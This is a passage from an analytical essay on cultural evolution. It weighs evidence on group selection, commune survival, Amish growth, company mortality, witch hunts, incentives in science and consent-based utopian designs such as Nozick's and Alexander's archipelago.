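where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group with the trait, and p̄ is the average of the two. If 70 per cent of one village and 30 per cent of the next think that a thief should pay double, F_ST is 0.16. If the figures are 60 and 40, it falls to 0.04. It is 0 when the villages are alike and 1 when everyone in one village has the trait and nobody in the other does. Language often comes near 1. As Discover's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* points out, one can often tell neighbouring peoples apart perfectly by their speech when they look the same.

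F_ST matters most for customs that put the individual at a disadvantage, such as fighting for the group. People who don't fight do better than the fighters in their own group, but groups with many fighters do better than groups with few. Price's equation weights the advantage between groups by F_ST and the disadvantage within groups by 1 − F_ST. The custom therefore spreads only if the advantage of a group where everyone follows it, compared with a group where nobody does, is more than (1 − F_ST)/F_ST times the individual's disadvantage within the group.

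Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, estimated the cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring countries. They used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes and beliefs, for the cultural differences and published genetic data for the genetic ones. The average F_ST was about 0.08 for culture and 0.005 for genes. At these values, the group's advantage would have to be about twelve times the individual's disadvantage for a cultural trait to spread, and about two hundred times for a genetic one.

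Migration explains much of the gap, because newcomers keep their genes but can adopt local customs. Bownds (2009), in *Prosociality in large human groups more*, quotes the paper's argument that when winners routinely absorb losers, conformity and other kinds of resocialisation can make cultural selection powerful while neighbouring groups stay genetically almost the same. The defeated Mae Enga who moved in with relatives are an example, although they had less to relearn than foreigners would have.

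Bell and colleagues show that selection between groups is possible, but not that it happens. They compared modern nations, and people in two countries may answer a survey differently because of their incomes, schools or laws. If so, the difference could disappear within a generation of the laws changing, and selection would have little to act on. Their argument about absorption also has a gap. In a commentary, Carlos Santana and colleagues (2016) observe that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a successful group's traits. When people mix a conqueror's religion with their own, the conqueror's success doesn't explain why they adopted one rite and not another.

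### Cooperation among Kenyan herders

In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) tested whether people are more willing to help strangers from groups like their own, as they should be if customs about helping strangers evolved through competition between cultural groups. They studied four herding peoples of northern Kenya, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who compete for pasture and water and raid one another's cattle.

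Interviewers asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about theft, raiding, family life, dress and other matters. Answers differed little between clans of the same people or between territorial sections of the Turkana, with F_ST between 0.002 and 0.058. They differed more between peoples, with F_ST between 0.087 and 0.215. The largest genetic F_ST in a study of 27 neighbouring peoples in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was 0.002.

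Participants also heard 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock, and said whether the act was right. Some heard that the stranger was from the same clan, some that he was from another clan, and some that he was from another people. Approval of cooperation fell as cultural difference grew. When F_ST rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a participant would favour the cooperative act nearly halved. Geographic distance had no significant effect once the model included F_ST. Differences in norms about raiding predicted cooperation best, as one might expect if war decided which groups did well.

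Handley and Mathew argue against several rival explanations. If people helped neighbours out of familiarity, distance should have mattered. Finding it easier to coordinate with people who follow the same rules would not be enough, because the stories involved giving something up. They also doubt that each group simply adopts the rules that suit its members, because raiding is so deadly. In one Turkana area it causes half of all deaths among adult men, and elders try from time to time to negotiate peace. Yet the norms still favour raiding other peoples while protecting nearly a million fellow Turkana.

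This last argument is good, but the statistics behind the main result are weaker than they look. F_ST and distance were highly correlated (0.93), which makes it hard to separate their effects. The analysis also assigned the same F_ST, an average over all six pairs of peoples, to almost every participant who heard about a stranger from another people. F_ST therefore mostly measured whether the stranger belonged to the participant's own people. The main result shows little more than that herders favour their own people over others, which many theories would predict.

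The exception was the Rendille, some of whom heard stories about a stranger who was specifically Samburu. This group could have given the theory a sharper test, but their answers contradicted its prediction. They approved of cooperating with Samburu more often than with Rendille of another clan, although the other clan was culturally closer. Handley and Mathew explain that the Rendille are few and militarily weak and need the Samburu as friends, and that elders may have settled the rule by discussion, which would make it deliberate design. A survey taken at one time also cannot show whether cultural similarity or cooperation came first, since peoples who cooperate for other reasons will meet more often and may grow alike by copying one another. The interviews also recorded only what people said was right, and a Turkana man who approves of sharing a well might still chase a stranger away from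 it in a drought.

### Communes and costly rules

Founders of communes choose their rules, and many communes fail within a few years, so researchers can compare how long communes with different rules last. Older studies found that religious communes lasted much longer than secular ones. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites a study of 143 American communes between 1776 and 1900, in which 63 per cent of the religious communes and 17 per cent of the secular ones lasted ten years. One possible reason it mentions is that a religious commune can promise rewards in the next life, which nobody can verify. Members of a secular commune expect to be happier soon, and they leave if they aren't.

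The anthropologist Richard Sosis and the psychologist Eric Bressler published a more detailed test in 2003. They counted the burdensome rules in 83 nineteenth-century American communes, such as bans on meat, coffee, tobacco or alcohol, mandatory celibacy, and limits on clothing or contact with outsiders. Religious communes had on average more than twice as many of these rules as secular ones. Among religious communes, those with more rules lasted longer, but among secular communes the number of rules made no clear difference to how long they lasted.

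The economist Laurence Iannaccone had already explained why a rule that requires sacrifice might help a religious group, in papers published in 1992 and 1994. Much of what a congregation offers, such as lively singing or help in illness, depends on how much everyone contributes. A *free rider* takes the benefits and contributes little. If a church forbids alcohol and dancing, someone who comes only for weddings and free meals will probably go elsewhere. Those who stay have fewer ways to spend a Saturday night, so they put more time into the church. A strict church can therefore leave its members better off than a lenient one would, even after accounting for what they give up. Past some point, further rules drive away more commitment than they create.

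In this explanation, people sort themselves between groups, which is a kind of migration. The rule might not make anyone more generous, because generous people might be the ones willing to accept it. Sosis and Bressler's results also leave the direction of cause uncertain. A commune that lasts fifty years has more time to add rules than one that lasts two, and founders with strong authority may produce both more rules and a longer-lasting commune. *Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018) reported a result similar to their secular one. It compared 11 secular groups, including four American student fraternities that make heavy demands on their members, and found that the demands groups made did not explain how much members trusted one another. Demanding rules may work only when a belief gives people a reason to accept them.

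Bader and colleagues tested whether religion itself helped modern communes survive. They took 550 communes from a directory published in 1995 and checked which still existed in 2000, using a later directory, telephone searches and letters. They found out what had happened to 454, of which 85 had disbanded. Of the religious communes, 86 per cent survived, compared with 78 per cent of the others. But religion had no significant effect in a regression that also took account of size, age, land ownership and several other features. In that regression, owning the land multiplied the odds of survival by about 2.5, each extra year of age raised the odds by 8 per cent, and a commune with twice as many members had odds about 39 per cent higher. Entry fees, income sharing and rural isolation, which are rough measures of strictness, made no significant difference.

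The data are too limited to support the paper's conclusion that religion has no simple, direct effect on survival. Missing information cut the regression to 233 communes, and religion was still estimated to multiply the odds of survival by about 1.5. With so few failures, the regression could easily miss a real effect of that size. The researchers also dropped 96 communes they couldn't trace, many of which had probably folded, and the directory left out monasteries and Hutterite colonies, the best-known examples of religious communities that last.

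Since Bader and his co-authors found that survival depended on land, size and age, communes may survive largely because of their resources rather than their rules. Selection could still favour habits that help a commune buy its land. However, none of these studies tracks whether daughter communes keep the parent commune's rules, so they give evidence that communes differ in survival but not that they pass on their rules.

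### Growth by birth: the Amish

A strict group can grow through births, without converting anyone. In 2001 the sociologists Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde estimated that conservative denominations' share of American Protestants rose over the twentieth century largely because their members had more children and had them earlier, which explained about three quarters of the increase. Iannaccone's account of strictness and conversion could explain only part of the rest.

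The Amish, a Protestant people who limit their use of cars, grid electricity and other technology, are a purer example. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimates that their North American population, counting children, grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to 411,000 in 2025, doubling roughly every twenty years. Few outsiders join, but couples have five or more children on average, and about 85 per cent or more of them choose baptism into the church as young adults.

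A group's growth through births depends on the number of children per couple multiplied by the share who stay. If an Amish couple has six children and 85 per cent of them stay, the couple leaves 5.1 Amish adults, about two and a half times its own number. If retention fell to half, the group would still grow by 50 per cent in a generation. It would stop growing only if two thirds of the children left. A church whose couples had two children each would shrink even if it lost only one child in twenty.

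The growth of the Amish is the clearest case here of a cultural trait spreading because its carriers multiply faster. Imitation and migration into the group play almost no part. Inheritance is strong, because most children take up their parents' way of life. The growth is mostly in the number of people, but congregations multiply too, because the Amish divide church districts that get too big to meet in members' homes.

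It is harder to say which Amish customs cause the growth. Farm work, an end to schooling at fourteen, the German dialect, the ban on owning cars and the shunning of baptised members who leave all occur together, and nobody can vary them one at a time. Differences between Amish churches offer a partial test. In the large settlement around Holmes County in Ohio, researchers have generally found that stricter churches keep more of their young people than more permissive ones, though stricter parents may differ in other ways. Amish congregations also choose some of their customs deliberately. They discuss new devices and vote on their rules, and they may keep out a device because they think it would draw their children away.

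### The death rate of companies

Firms die far more often than nations and leave better records than clans. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009 in *The mortality of companies*. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped. Half of the companies that entered in any year disappeared within about a decade. Estimates of this half-life ranged from 7 to 12 years depending on the method, and the lowest left out companies still alive at the end of the study period. The death rate hardly depended on age, so a company listed for thirty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for five.

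At first sight, a death rate that stays flat with age counts against selection. If firms differ in lasting ways that affect survival, the death rate should fall as they age. Suppose half of a group of new firms have a practice that cuts their yearly risk of dying from 10 per cent to 4, and that firms never change their practices. In the first year, 7 per cent of all the firms die. After twenty years, nearly four fifths of the survivors have the practice, and the yearly death rate is down to 5.3 per cent. A flat rate is therefore some evidence that large, lasting differences of this kind are rare among listed companies.

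This is weak evidence, though. Older firms may become rigid or out of date, which could cancel the advantage of having survived. Firms may also change their practices every few years, so selection could be strong at any given time without affecting the age pattern. Death rates also don't measure growth. If well-run firms expand and badly run ones shrink, good practices can spread through an industry even when both kinds of firm disappear equally often.

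The deaths also had different causes. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 per cent, bankruptcy for 4.5 per cent and liquidation for 3.5 per cent. A company may disappear from the database because a rival admired its methods, bought it and adopted them throughout its own business, in which case the firm's practices have spread although the firm has died. Daepp and colleagues say that death in their sense need not mean failure.

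Their own results also give some reason to doubt that the rate is exactly constant. Companies that were larger when they entered tended to last longer. The fitted curves needed an allowance for companies that outlived the study, which suggests that more firms may last a very long time than a constant rate implies. At a rate of 10 per cent a year, about 4,500 out of a hundred million firms would reach a hundred years and none would reach two hundred, yet several companies in Japan and Europe are much older than that. Listed companies have also already survived their riskiest period. *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022) treats early and mature mortality as separate patterns and suggests that the death rate of young companies has risen over time, perhaps because people can now start a business with little money and abandon it just as easily.

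Studies of productivity come closer to measuring selection directly, because they separate improvement within workplaces from gains made when one workplace replaces another. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found in 2006 that nearly all the growth in labour productivity in American retailing during the 1990s came from new shops that were more productive than the ones that closed, while shops that stayed open barely improved. This is strong evidence of selection among shops, although many of the new ones belonged to national chains, whose managers had decided how they would work and where they would open.

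Handley and Mathew cite a finding that more competition between firms led to more cooperation within them, and describe it as the most direct support for cultural group selection to date. Uncooperative firms may have failed, as the theory predicts. But competition could also have changed behaviour inside firms, if managers who feared for the business started rewarding teamwork or employees worried about their jobs cooperated more without being told to.

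### Hanson on cultural drift

In essays since 2024, the economist Robin Hanson has argued that selection still works well on firms but has become too weak to keep whole cultures in good order. He thinks company cultures go wrong all the time, as habits that once helped a firm become obstacles that its managers often can't fix. He argues that the economy suffers little because there are many firms, customers leave the bad ones, and new ones replace them.

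Some traits can vary within a society in this way, including technologies and methods of business. Others only work if most people share them, such as what earns respect, when to marry and how many children to have. Hanson argues that these shared traits can evolve only by competition between whole cultures. This requires many different cultures, frequent success and failure among them, and change within each that is slow enough for selection to keep up. A few centuries ago, he says, the world had thousands of peasant cultures with barely enough food. War, famine and disease regularly destroyed the ones that coped badly, and customs changed slowly. Since then, nations have absorbed the local cultures, and educated people across the world have come to share many values. Peace and wealth let badly adapted cultures survive for a long time, while their own members push for faster change than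 before. Hanson calls the resulting change in values, which selection no longer corrects, *cultural drift*.

Hanson's main evidence is the fall in births. For decades, most rich countries have had too few births to replace their populations, and South Korean women now have fewer than one child each on average. People who adopt a low-fertility way of life leave fewer descendants to carry it on, so Hanson considers this a clear example of a maladaptive trait that spread anyway. He expects small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to become a larger share of the population as a result.

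The figures support the contrast with firms. Half of all listed companies disappear in about ten years, whereas a state can go for centuries without being replaced. But Hanson's picture of the past requires stronger selection than the New Guinea figures support. Clans there died out often, yet spreading one useful custom this way would still have taken 500 years or more, and Turchin thinks that whole peoples hardly ever died out. If that was typical, selection among cultures was already weak when most people were peasants, and something other than selection must have produced much of their culture. Selection may have been much stronger on the steppe frontier.

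Cultural variety also remains. Handley and Mathew cite research that found F_ST values of 0.10 to 0.20 between countries in the World Values Survey, as large as those between the herding peoples of Kenya. Hanson could answer that the trend matters more than the average difference, because countries that disagree about religion and authority have nearly all moved towards fewer children.

Another reply is that cultures can learn from one another without any of them dying out. Governments copied vaccination, compulsory schooling and central banking from countries where these seemed to work. Such imitation can spread a custom within decades, but which customs spread depends on what people see as success. If they admire wealth and education, they may also copy the small families of the wealthy and educated, and so spread the low fertility that worries Hanson.

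People can also change a shared norm on purpose, as the Rendille elders may have done over the Samburu. Hanson doubts that deliberation can replace selection, since people judge a proposed change by values that have themselves drifted. This is a serious problem for questions about what is worth wanting, but less so where members of a culture can see that a custom defeats their own aims. In surveys, women in many rich countries say they want more children than they have, so people can try to make larger families easier without first escaping their culture's values. Attempts so far have had modest results, and births kept falling in several countries whose governments spent heavily on them.

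## Whether what spreads is good for the people who carry it

Customs that help people have more children do not always improve their lives. People who have small families leave fewer descendants, but they may well live better, with more money and more sleep. Early farmers raised more children than foragers did, yet Waring and Wood note in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution* that health and nutrition got worse in the early generations of the first farming societies. Farming still spread over most of the world.

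Biologists call a relation between two species *mutualist* if both gain and *parasitic* if one gains at the other's expense, usually measuring gains and losses in offspring. For customs and institutions, welfare is the better measure. A structure is mutualist if its carriers' lives go better with it than without it, parasitic if they go worse, and neutral if it makes little difference. In *Parasites of the Mind*, Boudry and Hofhuis (2018) also reject equating cultural parasites with culture that reduces reproduction. By a reproductive standard, contraception would count as a parasite even when a woman is glad to have it.

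Whether a structure is a parasite often depends on what it is compared with. A conscript might be better off in a world without armies, but worse off if his country alone had none and a neighbour invaded. A structure can also be good for some carriers and bad for others, as serfdom was for landlords and serfs. Asking the carriers may not settle the question, since growing up under an arrangement shapes what people want from it.

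### From parents, peers and strangers

A parasite that can pass only from a mother to her offspring can't spread if its host has none, so natural selection should keep it fairly mild. One that passes between unrelated hosts can kill its host and still spread, if it reaches another first. In 1993 the biologist Allen Herre found this pattern in the roundworms that live on Panamanian fig wasps. Species with more chances to pass between unrelated wasps did their hosts more harm.

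Culture can also pass *vertically*, from parent to child. It passes *horizontally* between people of the same generation, and *obliquely* from older people who are not the learner's parents, such as teachers and priests. The number of adult carriers that one carrier leaves in the next generation is roughly

R = vn + c

where n is the number of children raised per adult, v is the share of them who take up the custom, and c is the number of other people whom the carrier brings in. The custom spreads if R is above 1. For the Amish, who win few converts, c is close to zero. A custom that passes only from parent to child can't spread if it badly damages its carriers' ability to raise a family.

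A practice can spread even if the people who carry it have no children, as long as they recruit enough others. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex even to married couples, grew to several thousand members in the nineteenth century through converts and the orphans they took in. Once few people were joining, the sect shrank to a handful. Priestly celibacy has lasted much longer because lay Catholics keep raising boys who might become priests.

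This argument gives some reason to trust old family customs more than a fashion that spread through a city last month. But vertical transmission protects births rather than welfare. For centuries Chinese mothers bound their daughters' feet, which crippled the girls but improved their chances of marriage. Horizontal transmission can also do much good, as when doctors persuaded one another to wash their hands. Its main danger may be speed. *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (Waring and Wood, 2021) notes that the time between learning something and passing it on ranges from seconds to decades, so an idea can reach millions before anybody knows what it does to them.

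Beliefs and practices spread differently from diseases in several ways. People choose whom and what to imitate, and they rebuild what they learn instead of passively receiving it. This gives them a defence that the hosts of a disease lack. *Trust and Cooperation* quotes Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd as saying that beliefs leading to "early death or social stigma will disappear". That is too strong, because a martyr's death can win converts and a book can spread its author's beliefs after the author dies, whereas a virus usually needs a living host.

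Harm and contagion are also linked differently in beliefs than in viruses. A virus damages the body partly by multiplying in it, and the more copies it makes, the more it may pass on. A belief doesn't use up its carrier's tissues to spread, so anyone who claims that a particular belief spreads because it does harm has to show how.

### European witch hunts

Hofhuis and Boudry (2019), in *‘Viral’ Hunts?*, try to show this for the witch hunts in which Europeans killed tens of thousands of people between about 1430 and 1750. Belief in harmful magic was much older. What changed in the fifteenth century was that several fears gradually combined into what historians call the cumulative concept of witchcraft:

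- Witches had made a pact with the Devil, so a neighbour with a bad reputation became an enemy of all Christians.
- They met at night gatherings called sabbats, so every witch could name others.
- They could fly, so her accomplices might live in distant towns.
- Their crime was secret and exceptional, so courts could drop the usual limits on torture.

Together, these ideas could turn one accusation into hundreds. A hailstorm might lead to a trial, and the accused might confess under torture and name others.

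The anthropologist Marvin Harris thought the witch-hunting system was "too well designed" to lack a hidden purpose. Hofhuis and Boudry agree that it looks designed but think nobody designed it. People held many different ideas about witches. Those that happened to set off large hunts attracted more attention, so more people adopted them, and the next hunts drew on those ideas.

Their main example is the hunt around Trier in western Germany in about 1590. Interrogators had usually settled for up to twenty accomplices per suspect, but one suspect there named sixty. The hunt killed hundreds, among them Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials. News sheets, sermons and chronicles carried the story across Europe, and Peter Binsfeld, a bishop who had taken part, wrote a widely used manual. Large sabbats, child witnesses and low standards of proof then became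 prominent in hunts elsewhere, including those at Bamberg and Würzburg. In the province of Holland, by contrast, people who spoke of sabbats at all imagined a modest dance with a few witches nearby. Trials there rarely led to more than a few executions and gave outsiders little to copy.

Some people did try to spread witch-hunting on purpose, including Heinrich Kramer, a friar who published the *Hammer of Witches* in 1487. But he barely mentioned the sabbat, the idea that would have helped him most, and a long lull in the trials followed.

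Many scholars have instead looked for people who gained from witch trials. Harris thought the rich were turning the anger of the poor against imaginary enemies. Others have proposed that men were subduing women, that city elites were disciplining peasants, or that officials wanted the victims' property. Hofhuis and Boudry report that most specialists now reject these as general explanations. The documents show frightened people discussing how to stop witches and reveal no hidden plan. About a quarter of the victims were men, women often made the accusations, and Catholics tried Catholics. Trials were expensive, and the victims' property rarely went to their persecutors. At Trier, the authorities gave in to popular demand and put their own positions at risk.

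These are good reasons to reject a conspiracy, but elites can benefit from something they did not plan. In 2018 the economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ published an analysis of more than 43,000 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries. Trials were most intense where Catholics and Protestants competed hardest for followers. Leeson and Russ argue that each church used trials to advertise its power to protect people from Satan. Trials of Catholics by Catholics would fit this well, since a church would want to impress its own wavering members. The theory helps explain where and when hunts occurred, but it is less help in explaining why belief in the sabbat became so prominent, which is Hofhuis and Boudry's main question. A bishop could also have sincerely feared witches and still gained followers by hunting them.

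Hofhuis and Boudry also reject selection between groups as an explanation. Large witch hunts seldom struck the same place twice, and they tended to leave communities weaker and more divided. So the concept of witchcraft was probably parasitic on most of the towns that adopted it, even if a few accusers got rid of an enemy. It is less certain that selection produced the concept. The evidence that people copied the most destructive versions more than others comes from a few famous hunts, and stories of sabbats may have arisen independently wherever interrogators suspected a conspiracy and tortured people until they named accomplices. But Europeans already told stories about heretics and Jews meeting at night, so selection would only have had to favour a deadly combination of existing ideas.

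After the 1630s the hunts became smaller. Hofhuis and Boudry compare this to a disease that kills too many hosts and gives way to milder strains. But diseases don't always become milder, and in this case people understood at least part of what had gone wrong. Critics attacked the trial procedures, and within a few decades people in Trier recalled the hunt with anguish in the city's own records.

### Laboratories and the measures that reward them

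The witch-hunters were mistaken about the world. A structure can also get worse when the people in it are honest and well informed, as Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, show with a simulation of a hundred laboratories. Each laboratory tests hypotheses, of which one in ten is true, and has two main traits. *Power* is its chance of detecting a true hypothesis. *Effort* is the care it takes to avoid *false positives*, results that support a false hypothesis. If W is power and e is effort, on a scale from 1 to 100, the chance of a false positive is

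α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

and the chance of starting a new study in each round is

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

Careful laboratories therefore make fewer mistakes but do fewer studies. Journals publish every new positive result and no new negative ones.

At the end of each round, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten at random, and the one with the most credit from publications founds a new laboratory. The new laboratory inherits the founder's methods, with occasional small changes. No laboratory cheats or changes its methods to get ahead.

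The laboratories began with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false positive rate of 5 per cent. When effort could evolve, it fell almost to its minimum, because laboratories that make less effort publish more. According to the equations, a laboratory at the starting effort publishes about one paper every 13 rounds, and 36 per cent of its findings are false. At the lowest effort, it publishes about two papers every three rounds, nearly nine times as many, and 88 per cent of its findings are false.

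Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat one another's studies, under conditions very favourable to replication. Journals accepted every replication, and if one failed, the original laboratory lost a hundred times the credit its finding had earned. Effort still collapsed, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. In a simpler version without evolution, frequent replication could make careful laboratories more successful on average, but the most successful were still careless laboratories that nobody had caught.

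This depends heavily on the model's rule for picking winners. The best of ten laboratories founds the next one, so a lucky few count for more than the average. If universities hired from a wider group of competent researchers, replication might work better. The rule against negative results matters too. If journals published every study regardless of its results, the least careful laboratories would publish only 1.6 times as much as the careful ones, instead of nearly nine times. Some journals are moving in this direction by accepting studies before the results are in.

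Evidence from real science is suggestive. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period despite repeated appeals from statisticians. It did not clearly get worse either, although one would expect a decline if selection were still degrading methods. Smaldino and McElreath say the data are not conclusive, and that committees in many fields also judge the quality of a researcher's work.

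Poor scientific methods can help a laboratory head build a successful career, while careful rivals lose their jobs and patients may get treatments that don't work. A practice can therefore spread by benefiting the carriers whom others copy, even when most people would be better off without it.

*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) extends the idea to any competition judged by a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for the real goal, such as test scores for schools or profit for firms. In Braganza's model, as in Smaldino and McElreath's, losers may drop out and winners pass on their practices. But his competitors also choose how hard to work, and they care about both surviving and doing their jobs well.

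Braganza draws the proxy and the goal as two directions and measures the proxy's information by the cosine of the angle between them. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so a school that teaches only for the test still achieves half as much real learning as it would by aiming the same work at learning. At 90 degrees it achieves none, and beyond that it does harm. In the model, practices drift towards the proxy but settle at a level that depends on how informative the proxy is and how much people want to do good work. Competitors also work hardest when competition is moderate rather than very mild or very fierce.

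This is less bleak than the laboratory model, in which effort has no such stopping point. But nobody has measured the angle for real schools or firms, and Braganza admits that much of the evidence for corrupted measures comes from interviews, editorials and surveys.

### How institutions can serve their carriers

Many structures that have spread widely have done people enormous good. In 1800 roughly four children in ten died before age five, and now fewer than one in twenty do. This decline took sewers, vaccines, schools and trade in food, which parents couldn't have provided alone. They depended on states, firms and scientific institutions.

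Large groups have an advantage because one person can solve a problem for everybody. Waring and Wood describe the effort a group spends on a new skill as the effort of inventing it once plus the effort of teaching it. If inventing a better plough takes a thousand hours and learning to make one takes ten, a village of a hundred people needs about two thousand hours, compared with a hundred thousand if each villager had to invent it separately. Waring and Wood also cite work by Simon Powers and colleagues, who argue that institutions can make cooperation benefit each individual. For example, a court that enforces contracts lets strangers trade without first becoming friends.

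Korea shows how much institutions can affect people's lives. North and South shared a language and a long history when the country split in 1945, but South Koreans are now many times richer and live years longer. Yet both states have lasted since 1948. An institution can survive for generations without serving most of its people, so its survival is poor evidence that it serves them.

What spreads seems most likely to benefit its carriers when the people who decide whether to keep it soon feel its effects and can see what caused them. A farmer who tries a new seed knows by the next harvest whether it was worth planting. Witch-hunters got misleading feedback, because torture produced the confessions that seemed to prove them right. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, nobody who decides which research methods spread can see whether a finding is true.

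### Whether people are becoming parts of something larger

In an *evolutionary transition in individuality*, organisms that once lived and reproduced independently become parts of a larger one. Single cells became parts of animals, and ants that could once breed became workers that raise a queen's young. Such transitions typically bring a division of labour, new ways of passing on information, and limits on the parts' reproduction. They matter for welfare because the whole can benefit from something that harms its parts. Human fingers, for example, separate before birth because the cells between them die. Cells presumably have no welfare, but people could be made worse off if a group benefited in a similar way.

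In 2007 the biologist Stephen Stearns asked whether humans had stalled partway through such a transition. People depend on one another as heavily as ants do, but nearly all can still have children. According to Waring and Wood (2021), Stearns reasoned that migration keeps groups genetically alike and trade makes them depend on one another, and that both weaken the genetic selection between groups that could complete the transition. They also cite Eörs Szathmáry, who helped found the theory of such transitions and thinks that human groups are too short-lived for a transition in the purely biological sense.

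Waring and Wood reply that the transition is still going on, but that culture is driving it. In their 2021 review and 2025 paper, they argue that humans are moving from genetic to cultural inheritance, and that this shift makes the group more important than the individual because so many cultural adaptations belong to groups. Migration is then less of an obstacle, since newcomers can adopt local customs.

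Waring and Wood divide the transition into three stages. First, genes that helped people learn from others became more common. Then genes and culture evolved together, as when dairy farming favoured people who could digest milk as adults. In the third stage, culture solves problems before genes can respond. For example, caesarean sections save women whose narrow birth canals would once have killed them, so natural selection no longer removes the genes involved. Waring and Wood think humans entered this stage recently and are far from completing the transition. Stearns measured progress by the correlation between genes and culture. Waring and Wood expect this correlation to fall in the third stage, so they take its decline as a sign that the transition is advancing.

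Waring and Wood propose two indices to track the transition. One is culture's share of the variation in people's traits that genes and culture together explain. The other is F_ST for fitness, the share of variation in fitness that lies between groups. Both should approach 1 as the transition nears its end. Waring and Wood give no measured values for either, so their view of the current stage rests on examples.

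The indices could also be misleading. If every child in a country gets the same vaccine, vaccination explains none of the differences in health between those children. The first index could therefore fall while culture became more important. The second would be high if couples had six children each in one country and one each in another, even if the two countries never competed and neither acted as a unit.

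Waring and Wood consider falling birth rates perhaps the strongest evidence that culture is displacing genetic inheritance. They may be right about inheritance, but falling birth rates are weak evidence that groups are becoming individuals. When ant workers stopped breeding, the queen bred for the colony, but nobody has more children to make up for South Koreans having fewer, so both their families and the nation shrink.

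Other objections concern what the new individual would be. A cell belongs to one body, but an engineer can belong to a firm, a church and a state at once, and leave any of them. The psychologist Selin Kesebir therefore thinks the comparison with a superorganism fits humans poorly. Trade remains a problem for the cultural version too, because a country that relies on its rivals for food and medicine may be worse off if it destroys them. *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution* questions the focus on culture and suggests that growing grain may itself have changed the individual's place in the group, much as growing fungus did for some ants and termites.

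Even if Waring and Wood are right that people increasingly rely on groups, people need not end up worse off. In one of their examples, a family connected to the municipal water supply depends on the town more than a family with its own well does, and is often healthier for it. Reliance on groups can also harm people, since a state that provides clean water can also send them to war. Waring and Wood say that they do not rank societies morally, and Wood warns in Tech Explorist's *Culture could be reshaping human evolution right now* that cultural evolution can have "brutal consequences".

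## Plans for society that rest on individual consent

If customs and institutions can spread without benefiting the people who carry them, one safeguard is to let each person refuse them. A *consent-based design* is a plan for society in which an arrangement is legitimate if each person subject to it agrees to it and may leave. A church, nation or firm has no claim on anyone beyond what that person accepts. People can live as strictly or as strangely as they like, and leaving is the one guaranteed remedy for someone who comes to dislike a community.

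The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known plan of this kind in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He lists nearly forty people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Frank Sinatra, and asks whether one kind of life would be best for all of them. He thinks not, and concludes that "utopia will consist of utopias". According to Ramsahoye, Nozick's plan has become the closest thing effective altruists, rationalists and AI alignment researchers have to a consensus about what a good society would look like after human-level AI.

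### Worlds that people can imagine and leave

Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which you can create a world by imagining it, fill it with whatever people you like, and live there. Every rational person in it has the same power. They can stay or leave for a world they have imagined themselves, whose inhabitants can leave in turn. Nozick calls a world an *association* if everyone may leave it and an "east-berlin" if some may not. An association is stable if none of its members can imagine another association that they would rather live in and whose members would choose to stay.

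In Nozick's thought experiment, a man who imagines a world where he is emperor over a thousand servants will soon be alone, because the servants will leave for a similar world without an emperor. Nozick argues that in a stable association people get roughly what their presence is worth to the others. Suppose nine people's life together is worth 90 to them, in some common measure, and your joining would raise the total to 100. They won't give you more than 10, since they would then do better without you. If they give you only 6, another nine people like them can offer you 7 and still gain 3. The bidding stops when you get about 10. In this argument, people don't need a vote or a minimum wage to avoid exploitation, as long as they can leave without losing anything and other groups are always there to bid for them.

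Nozick admits that in the real world people can't create the neighbours they want, communities can attack one another, and finding a better community and moving there takes time and money. Some communities may also keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He therefore proposes a minimal state with many voluntary communities inside it. The state must respect individual liberty, but a community may ban private property or require daily prayer if its members agree.

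Nozick distinguishes three kinds of utopian. Imperialistic utopians would force everyone into one kind of community, missionary utopians would persuade everyone to join it, and existential utopians just want it to be available to those who like it. His framework excludes only the imperialists, so it would allow missionaries to convert the whole world.

### Three later versions

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas starts from freedom of conscience in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). Nobody should have to live in a way they think is wrong, so people must be free to associate and to leave. Kukathas pictures society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. He does not require people to have actively chosen their way of life. In one of his examples, a Malaysian fisherman's wife has never considered any other life, but he considers her free because she accepts the life she has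 and nobody is making her act against her conscience.

Scott Alexander proposed a similar plan out of a different concern in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. A cigarette advertisement forces nobody to smoke, but more people will smoke if they see it. If the law ignores such indirect harms, people can't protect the culture they live in. If it bans them, every group can claim that its opponents' way of life damages society, and the old fights over whose values to impose start again. Alexander's solution is to let people with similar values found communities as strict as they like on newly discovered islands. Dieters, for instance, could have an island where nobody leaves open boxes of doughnuts in the staff room. The blog Survey & Range lists five versions of this archipelago idea, including Alexander's and the "patchwork" of small states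 proposed by Nick Land and Curtis Yarvin.

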